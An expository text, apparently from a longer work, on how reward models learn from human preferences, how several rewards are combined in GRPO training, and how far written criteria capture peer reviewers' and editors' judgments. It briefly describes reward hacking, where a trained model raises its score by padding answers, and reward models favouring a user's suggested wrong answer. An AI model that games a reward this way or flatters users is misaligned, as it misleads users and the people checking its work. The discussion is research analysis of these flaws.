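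## Training on human preferences: when one criterion takes over

Developers can also use a model that judges written answers to train another model. They collect pairs of answers in which people have picked the better one, and fit a *reward model* that gives every answer a single score. The second model then learns to write answers that score highly. The balance between criteria can disappear while the reward model learns to score answers or while the second model learns to raise its score. Tests from 2026 found both problems. Some newer reward models no longer favoured long answers but penalised them instead, and when developers added several rewards together, one could outweigh the rest.

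### From choices to a score

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that people choose answer A over answer B with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 75%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

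Reward models are fitted to human preferences with the same logistic regression that policy capturing uses for choices between two cases, except that no researcher lists the cues. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it learns the cues from the text. It can therefore use cues nobody thought to code, but it doesn't produce a list of cue weights that anyone could check.

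To train the second model, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

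Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of the pairs. A reward model that only counted words would match 80% of people's choices. The second model could then raise its score by padding its answers without improving them. This is another case of causal confusion, like the dashboard light.

Reward models give long answers high scores whether or not the answers help, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Singhal and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023. The 2026 paper adds that other surface features can raise a score, including bold text, extra paragraphs and exclamation marks.

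In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how far this still holds in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. For each school maths problem in a set, they used a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and the same correct answer padded to about 477. A reward model that is unaffected by length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

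None of the five did. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, could not tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

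The penalty for length appeared only when the length changed and the answer stayed correct. An ordinary correlation would have missed it, because on a broader benchmark the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27), probably because longer answers there were often better. However, padding also makes an answer more tedious, and a reader might reasonably mark it down for that.

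In everyday use the effect is now fairly small. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.10 across the five models. If scores and lengths follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of the 64 answers would be about a quarter of a standard deviation longer or shorter than average. Fein and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.04 by finding and removing the direction in the network's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones. Accuracy on the benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

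Other cues were harder to remove. When a user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models favor the user's answer less when it was right. A user's opinion is real evidence about the correct answer, so it should have some weight, and deleting the cue can't set that weight correctly.

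### When no single score fits

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one score per answer can describe everyone's choices. That can fail even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare answers A, B and C, and each group cares about a different criterion:

| Group's criterion | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
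| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why no score can fit preferences that form a cycle. In its example, two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. For a two-thirds probability of being preferred, an option's score must exceed the other's by ln 2, or about 0.69. A would have to lead B, B lead C, and C lead A, each by that amount. The leads around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08.

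If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then represents the raters as indifferent, although each has a clear order of preference. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last. It also gives A a 53% chance of beating C, although two-thirds of the raters prefer C to A. The ranking would come from how the developers collected the data, since the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

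Dong and colleagues point out that a cruder reward model can hide the conflict. If its internal description of the text can't distinguish A from C, it must give them equal scores, which removes the cycle but also loses real information about the two answers. A more detailed description recovers that information but exposes the cycle. The researchers measured both effects on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As the descriptions became more detailed, the loss from missing information fell and the loss from contradictory preferences rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

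Professionals who share training may contradict one another less than people do about jokes and sushi, which are matters of taste. But colleagues can still differ as much as the two rheumatologists who shared patients, and pooling their choices could then cause the same problem.

### When one reward drowns out the others

Many training runs now add up several rewards, some from reward models and some from programs that check a rule. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, who trained a model to lay out presentation slides, worked out what GRPO does with such a sum. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the first reward within a group of answers, z₁ that reward in standard units, and σ_R the standard deviation of the total. Then:

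normalised total = (σ₁/σ_R)·z₁ + (σ₂/σ_R)·z₂ + …

Each reward's weight therefore depends on how much it varies, regardless of how important the designer meant it to be. If the rewards are independent, the standard deviation of their sum, σ_R, is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, their total has a standard deviation of √1.01, or about 1.005, and correlates at 0.995 with the first reward and 0.10 with the second. An answer that is one standard deviation better on the second reward loses all of that advantage if it is a tenth of a standard deviation worse on the first. Dividing by σ_R neither causes nor corrects this imbalance, because it scales both rewards equally.

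Pan and colleagues also simulated four rewards in groups of eight answers. One reward already dominated when its standard deviation was about three times that of the others. At that ratio, the formula gives a correlation with the total of 0.87 for the dominant reward and 0.29 for each of the others.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simple remedy, which is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up. In the example with two rewards, each would then correlate at 0.71 with the total. Pan and colleagues tested this on four faults that a program can measure: slides of the wrong shape, too much empty space, overlapping elements and lopsided layouts. They also rescaled the rewards to vary over similar ranges. Lower is better in the three middle columns.

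| Training | Slides close to the standard shape | Empty space | Overlaps | Lopsidedness | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 | 3.31 |
| Rewards simply added | 77% | 0.068 | 0.144 | 0.963 | – |
| Rescaled, then added | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 | 3.44 |
| Rescaled, normalised separately, then added | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 | 3.56 |

Simply adding the rewards made the model the best of all at balanced layouts, but its slides had more empty space and more overlaps than before training. Rescaling fixed most of these problems. Separate normalisation then improved shape, overlaps and the human rating, but made empty space and balance very slightly worse.

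This way of combining the scores did not match anyone's trade-off. Pan and colleagues had fitted a Bradley–Terry model to annotators' overall choices and used it to help decide which faults to work on, but in training all four faults counted equally. Normalising each fault's scores separately also changes how much one fault counts against another from prompt to prompt. If eight slides differ a lot in overlaps and hardly at all in empty space, the tiny differences in empty space get as much influence as the large ones in overlaps. A designer with a fixed idea of how many overlaps are worth a given amount of empty space would not decide that way.

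Results can also get worse on criteria that have no reward. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Pan and colleagues removed this penalty, all four measures improved well beyond the figures in the table, but the model stopped using most of its designs and produced slides from a few conservative templates.

### Weights that do not control the trade-off

Liu and colleagues had noticed that GRPO can lose information in a different way. Suppose a model writes two answers to be graded on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer passes both tests, the scores are the same, so passing the second test adds nothing to its score. Normalising the results of each test separately changes the scores in this second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

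The method helps less when criteria conflict. If two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, so the model learns nothing from the one case that requires a trade-off, although Liu and colleagues suggest that the method would still provide a signal there.

Weighting the criteria unequally gave poor control over the trade-off in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who rewarded models for solving maths problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The models learned to stay within the limit much more easily than to solve the problems. One model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers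 to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect.

Changing the rule worked better. Under the new rule, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME for the larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
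| Rewards added, then normalised | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Added, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalised separately, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The new rule is partly non-compensatory, since brevity can no longer make up for a wrong answer. Under this rule, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected. The rule suits a goal like correctness, which plainly comes first, but it would not suit a charge nurse's trade-off between waiting time and readiness for emergencies, where either can outweigh the other.

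### Honesty against kindness

Few studies have tracked how a trade-off changes during training. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does so using a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone asks what you thought of their cake, which you would give one star out of five, and you choose one of eight phrases to answer. "Terrible" is informative, "amazing" is kind, and "not amazing" is a bit of both.

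The model of polite speech gives each phrase a value:

value = w₁·(how well the listener can infer your real opinion) + w₂·(how good the opinion they infer would make them feel) + w₃·(how well the phrase conveys the image you want to project)

The speaker chooses more valuable phrases more often. The image the speaker wants to project, in the third term, is a balance between seeming kind and seeming informative, represented by φ, which runs from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights and φ from the phrases that language models chose.

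People the psychologists asked to be informative had a φ of 0.49, and those asked to be kind had a φ of 0.37. The same instructions moved models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same directions, but much further. An organisation that tells a model to be kind may therefore get far less candour than from an employee given the same instruction. Asking for both informativeness and kindness produced a more even balance. Without any such instruction, model versions that reasoned before answering had a φ more than 0.2 higher than those that did not.

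In the training study, the researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two preference data sets with each of two methods, making eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on the data set that emphasised following instructions and truthfulness raised the weight on being informative, while training on the one that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than either the data or the method. Qwen stayed more informative than Llama throughout, so an organisation's own preference data may not be enough to override a model's initial priorities.

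These estimates are fairly rough. On held-back choices by the commercial models, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for values picked at random. One of the training methods used a reward model that had been trained on parts of both data sets, which may have made the data sets look more alike than they are.

### Separate scores for separate criteria

One possible remedy is a reward model that scores each criterion separately. ArmoRM (2024) scores 19 objectives and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared it with a Skywork model that gives a single score. For each quality tested, such as safety or correctness, Nadaf listed the ten parts of each network that contributed most to the score. The lists for different qualities overlapped by 0.88 on average in the Skywork model (1 would mean identical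 lists) and by 0.50 to 0.58 in ArmoRM, which suggests that ArmoRM treats the qualities more separately.

The same study gives a reason for doubt. When Nadaf swapped the activity of individual model parts between a better and a worse answer, the parts with the largest contributions were not the ones that changed the score most. ArmoRM also gave higher scores to confident wording and heavy formatting, while the Skywork model penalised both. Each of those tests used only two pairs of answers, so they are very weak evidence. Still, a separate accuracy score does not prevent a bias towards confident wording if the people who rated accuracy were swayed by it. The experts who graded business answers tended to score an answer highly on every quality or on none.

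The slide experiment provides better evidence in favour. When Pan and colleagues used one overall rating from GPT-5-mini as the reward, people rated the slides 3.35, compared with 3.56 when the reward used four separate measures. But the separate measures were also more accurate, which could explain much of the improvement. Vision models were bad at judging a slide's shape, and GPT-5.2 passed almost every slide, including some that were nearly square.

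Another option is to label each criterion when collecting the data. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) consider a pair of images in which the overall winner is the uglier one. They argue that training on the overall label alone teaches the model to make uglier images. A single such pair does push the model towards everything about the winner, including its faults, but the argument is too strong as a general claim, because enough of these conflicting pairs would show how much beauty really matters. Jang and colleagues told the model which image had won on each criterion. Their method, trained only on conflicting pairs, beat standard training on randomly chosen pairs, while standard training on the conflicting pairs made the model worse.

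Even with separate labels, someone must still choose the weights. A developer could fit them to staff's overall choices, much as researchers refitted the weights of language model judges. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model choose them, following written guidelines. For each pair of answers, the model picks the relevant criteria, weights them, and scores the first answer against the second on each, from −2 to 2. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1, an answer that is slightly more accurate (+1) but much less clear (−2) gets (3 − 2)/4, or 0.25, and wins. Anyone can read the criteria and weights. Jia and colleagues report better results than single-score reward models on four benchmarks.

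However, they tuned the general guidelines to agree with people's overall choices on about 2,000 pairs, and guidelines can match those choices even with the wrong weights. Because the criteria and weights can change from pair to pair, the comparisons can form a cycle like the one among the three groups of raters. In training, the system compares every answer with one picked at random from the same group. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C would be rewarded when compared with A and penalized when compared with B.

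## Editors and peer reviewers: judgments that written criteria do not capture

A rubric can weigh only the criteria it includes. Peer review is a good place to study how much this matters, because conference reviewers often score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall recommendation. Researchers have used these scores to learn how a community of reviewers weighs its criteria. In 2026 another team gave models long lists of written criteria and fitted the weights to real decisions. In most fields, these models predicted the decisions less well than a model that read the text itself. More flexible ways of combining the criteria barely helped, which suggests that the shortfall came mostly from missing or badly measured criteria rather than wrong weights.

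### From criterion scores to a recommendation

The organisers of AAAI 2013, an artificial intelligence conference, wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe ones, and tried to set that trade-off by rule. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and were told to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any. Many reviewers ignored the rule. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) points out that it told them to strongly accept a clearly written paper even if it was below average on everything else.

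Noothigattu and colleagues learned a rule from reviews instead. They used 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to another conference, IJCAI 2017. Each review scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The researchers looked for a function f that turns the five scores, x, into a recommendation as close as possible to the reviewer's own, y:

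minimise the sum of |y − f(x)| over all reviews

The function f turns a paper's scores on the criteria into a recommendation. Its only restriction is that a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion can't get a lower recommendation. The function can therefore have thresholds and bends that a weighted sum can't.

Using absolute differences makes it harder for a reviewer to shift the rule towards a personal preference by exaggerating. Suppose three reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores but recommend 4, 6 and 7. The median, 6, minimizes the absolute differences, and it stays at 6 if the third reviewer exaggerates by writing 10. Minimizing squared differences would give the average, which the exaggeration would raise from 5.7 to 6.7, closer to the 7 the reviewer wanted. The researchers proved that, within the family of measures they considered, only absolute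 differences resist such exaggeration while meeting two other basic requirements. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criterion scores. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) tested modified versions of the requirements and found that resistance to exaggeration did not hold under them.

In the learned rule, technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect, so a paper could make up for weakness on one with strength on the other. Writing and relevance mattered only at the extremes. Very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it, but differences in between had no effect, so a single weight for writing would misdescribe the rule. The researchers varied two criteria at a time and held the other three at their most common values, so the pattern may differ for unusual papers.

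Using the rule's recommendations instead of the reviewers' would have kept 79.2% of the accepted papers and replaced about 135 of the 649. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the new list better because it reflects the community's view of the criteria, but there is no outcome to check this against. The rule differed from reviewers' recommendations by 0.47 points on average. This makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because the average comes from the reviews used to fit the rule, and five ten-point scales allow 100,000 combinations of scores.

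The criterion scores may also depend on the verdict. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may mark down its significance, and the rule would then describe how reviewers justify their verdicts. Most reviewers had assessed too few papers for the researchers to fit a separate rule to each reviewer, so theorists and experimenters who weigh the criteria differently share a single rule.

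### Language models as reviewers

Language models can write plausible reviews, but there is little evidence that they weigh criteria as human reviewers do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Human ratings distinguished papers chosen for a talk from those accepted only as posters, but none of the models' ratings did. The models also used a narrower range of the rating scale. Compared with human reviews, theirs more often criticized missing comparisons with other methods and less often raised computing costs.

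Novelty seems particularly hard for models to judge. In tests reported in *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), language models gave papers the highest novelty score whether experts had scored them high or low. A score that is the same for every paper can't affect their ranking, whatever weight the prompt gives it. More recent models can at least support their claims about novelty. *PRISM* (2026) checked such claims against earlier literature, and human and model reviewers both mostly scored between 0.73 and 0.87. But showing that a method is new doesn't settle how much its novelty should count, and the benchmark's developers caution against treating the score as evidence that models replicate human judgments of novelty.

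*Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that models focused more on technical validity than experts did. It also suggests that models may differ in how they translate strengths and weaknesses into a decision, but leaves that relationship for others to estimate. Counting complaints can't reveal it, because a reviewer may mention weak comparisons in every report and never reject a paper because of them.

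A model can also respond to a cue that no reviewer would list. In simulations reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers favoured papers written by language models. The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had outscored a human-written one by the widest margins. People judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one better in 33.3%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the models rewarded a style of writing that people did not value.

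### Programs, written criteria and full text

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's choices written criteria can carry. They collected 2.8 million texts and the choices people had made about them, and set up 42 prediction tasks in software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. For most tasks they compared three kinds of model:

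- The first uses only programs, which can check facts such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass.
- The second adds written criteria, such as "compares to appropriate baselines". A language model, Gemma-4-31B, scores each text on each criterion as 1, 0.5, 0 or not applicable, and a further model learns from past choices how to combine the scores.
- The third is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, trained on the texts and the choices made about them. Like a reward model, it can use cues that nobody has named.

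The researchers generated most of the criteria with automated methods that searched for differences between chosen and rejected texts. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

The *articulability gap* is the AUC of the full-text model minus the AUC of the written-criteria model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the share of predictable preference that written criteria carry is:

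share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with full text − 0.5)

For predicting acceptance at ICLR, the AUC was 0.668 with written criteria and 0.777 with the full-text model, a gap of 0.109. Since chance is an AUC of 0.5, the written criteria achieved 61% of the full-text model's improvement over chance. For predicting which papers would be heavily cited, the AUCs were 0.724 and 0.888, a gap of 0.164, and the written criteria achieved 58% of the improvement.

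Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable part of preferences in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and for between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These shares are calculated from the published AUC values.

| Choice the models predict | Who makes it | AUC, written criteria | AUC, full text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent place on a news homepage | Editors | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
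| At least three outlets cover a press release | Editors | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| A US agency responds to a public comment | Agency staff | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Readers respond to a news outlet's tweet | Readers | 0.600 | 0.646 | 68% |
| A paper gets a talk or spotlight | Conference chairs | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| ICLR accepts a paper | Conference chairs | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Researchers cite a paper heavily | Researchers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
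| A short story gets many upvotes | Readers | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Many of the 42 tasks don't involve experienced staff. Votes, citations and follower counts reflect what a crowd did, often over years, and on a question-and-answer site the person who asked the question chooses the "accepted" answer. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a choice. Within journalism, written criteria captured much more of what editors decided than of what readers did with tweets, which is encouraging for modeling an editor's policy.

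The homepage criteria accounted for 95% of what the full-text model could predict, but that model ranked only 74% of pairs correctly, so the criteria could still miss much of editors' judgment. Editors also consider the day's other stories, which are not in the article. Peer review allows a better comparison because each paper has several reviews. The average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicted ICLR's decision with an AUC of 0.881. Measured against those reviewers, the written criteria accounted for only 44% of what was predictable.

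### Missing criteria or wrong weights

A model based on written criteria can fall short because its list omits something or because it combines the listed criteria badly. Spangher and colleagues tested the second explanation by combining the same scores in many ways, including weighted sums, decision trees, neural networks and models that let criteria interact in pairs. On two tasks that involved predicting which answer would win a reward, the best combination improved the AUC by only 0.003 to 0.004. On ICLR decisions, neural networks lowered the AUC from 0.668 to between 0.626 and 0.640.

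They also tried to predict the full-text model's scores from the criteria. If that model were only better at weighing the same criteria, the criteria should reproduce its ranking, but the typical rank correlation across 12 tasks was only 0.56. Adding the part of its scores that the criteria did not explain to the written criteria raised the AUC for ICLR decisions from 0.668 to 0.732, closing 59% of the gap. For story upvotes, it closed 85%. The full-text model therefore used information that the criterion scores did not contain, much as experts' unlisted knowledge appears in the lens equation's C.

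Some of that information may concern listed criteria that Gemma measured badly. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for the 24 strongest peer-review criteria to suit Gemma, the AUC reached 0.694, higher than with the whole original list. That closes about a quarter of the gap for ICLR decisions. In the other tasks tested this way, new instructions made little difference.

Adjusting the weights in a rubric used to prompt a model therefore has limited value if the criteria are inadequate. The weights in these tests were already fitted to thousands of real choices, and a person setting them by hand would be unlikely to do better. The fitted weights may still differ from the reviewers' because, as with agreement on the waiting list, quite different weights can reach a similar AUC when most criteria favour the same paper. Only papers on which the criteria conflict, such as those that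 are novel but poorly tested, would show whether the weights match the reviewers' trade-offs.

### Signals that have nothing to do with quality

A model that reads the full text can also use accidental patterns in the data, which would inflate the gap. In a pooled set of papers from several conferences, the conference alone predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.819. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, while two of the other conferences release only about 5% of theirs, so most rejected papers in the data came from ICLR. The researchers therefore used only ICLR papers.

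The researchers searched every task for similar signals. They scrambled texts to see whether the model could still predict the choice, checked whether a suspicious feature predicted anything after holding related features fixed, and asked a language model whether each feature measured quality or circumstance. When they planted artificial signals, such as a footnote mark that appeared mostly on successful jokes, the procedure found all of them. They then removed the signals from the text, compared only texts that shared them, or subtracted their estimated effect from the model's score.

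The strictest version of this check subtracts every known nuisance feature at once. It leaves the peer-review results looking much weaker:

| Peer-review task | Written criteria | Full text | Full text after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR accepts a paper | 0.668 | 0.777 | 0.654 |
| A paper gets a talk or spotlight | 0.589 | 0.594 | 0.569 |
| Researchers cite a paper heavily | 0.724 | 0.884 | 0.773 |

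The third column gives figures for the model that reads only the text, without the criterion scores. After subtraction, the full-text model beat the written criteria only on citations. The nuisance features alone predicted ICLR's decisions with an AUC of 0.690, better than the written criteria did. The full-text model stayed ahead in three of the 13 tasks.

This check is deliberately strict, since it also removes real quality that accompanies a nuisance feature such as length. Spangher and colleagues therefore treat the corrected values as lower limits, but they do not consider the gap for ICLR decisions settled. They estimate that further searching could find more useful criteria for talks and citations. Both kinds of peer-review model were also given only titles and abstracts, so neither could assess whether a paper's experiments were sound, which is much of a reviewer's job. The evidence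 for a large gap is therefore stronger for readers' votes on stories than for conference chairs' decisions.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't fully put into words. Spangher and colleagues state that they have not shown that the articulability gap measures it. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap, such as differences between subfields and the chance that the model had seen the texts before, which leaves whatever their full-text model learned and their criteria missed. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might name criteria that the automated search did not find.

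One experiment suggests that descriptions of individual stories can capture much of what written criteria miss. The researchers had a language model describe each short story in 60 words without seeing its vote count, then trained a model to predict upvotes from the descriptions alone. Its AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for written criteria. The descriptions therefore recovered 77% of the full text's advantage over the criteria. They mostly reported plot and tone. Of the descriptions of popular stories, 41% mentioned a comic twist or subversion, compared with 31% of the rest. Someone can thus describe the relevant features of one story without being able to state a general rule for what makes stories good. However, the model that wrote the descriptions had to choose what to mention, and may have used some unstated judgment in doing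 so.

Two human annotators had a similar difficulty when they looked at texts that scored high with the full-text model but not on the written criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a surprise or a new idea. These qualities were easy to name but hard to define precisely enough for a language model to detect.

Asking a model for an overall verdict sometimes worked better than asking about each criterion. When Gemma predicted whether a paper would be highly cited, its AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.724 from written criteria. However, it may have memorized some famous papers, and on short stories its overall verdict was less accurate than the criteria.

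### The cost of choosing by written criteria

Given 100 pairs of ICLR submissions, each with one paper that reviewers had accepted and one they had rejected, the written-criteria model would pick the accepted paper about 67 times and the full-text model about 78 times. They would disagree on 31 pairs, and the full-text model would be right on 21 of those. When the models disagreed about citations, the full-text model was right 4.4 times as often as the written-criteria model, and when they disagreed about talks and spotlights, it was right 1.3 times as often.

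These results add no new evidence for the gap because they restate the difference in AUC, which is defined on exactly such pairs. They also have the same problems as that difference. If part of the full-text model's advantage comes from nuisance features, a conference that switched to that model would make choices closer to its past ones but might not choose better papers.

A separate test is whether each model ranks a successful submission first among its direct rivals. On a mathematics site, the written-criteria model ranked the accepted answer first for 50.1% of questions and the full-text model did so for 56.8%, compared with 42.4% for a random pick. Among stories written to the same prompt, the written-criteria model's top-ranked story was popular 66.7% of the time and the full-text model's 72.8%. Among software changes submitted to the same project, where experienced maintainers decide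 what to merge, each model's top-ranked change was merged 91.1% of the time.
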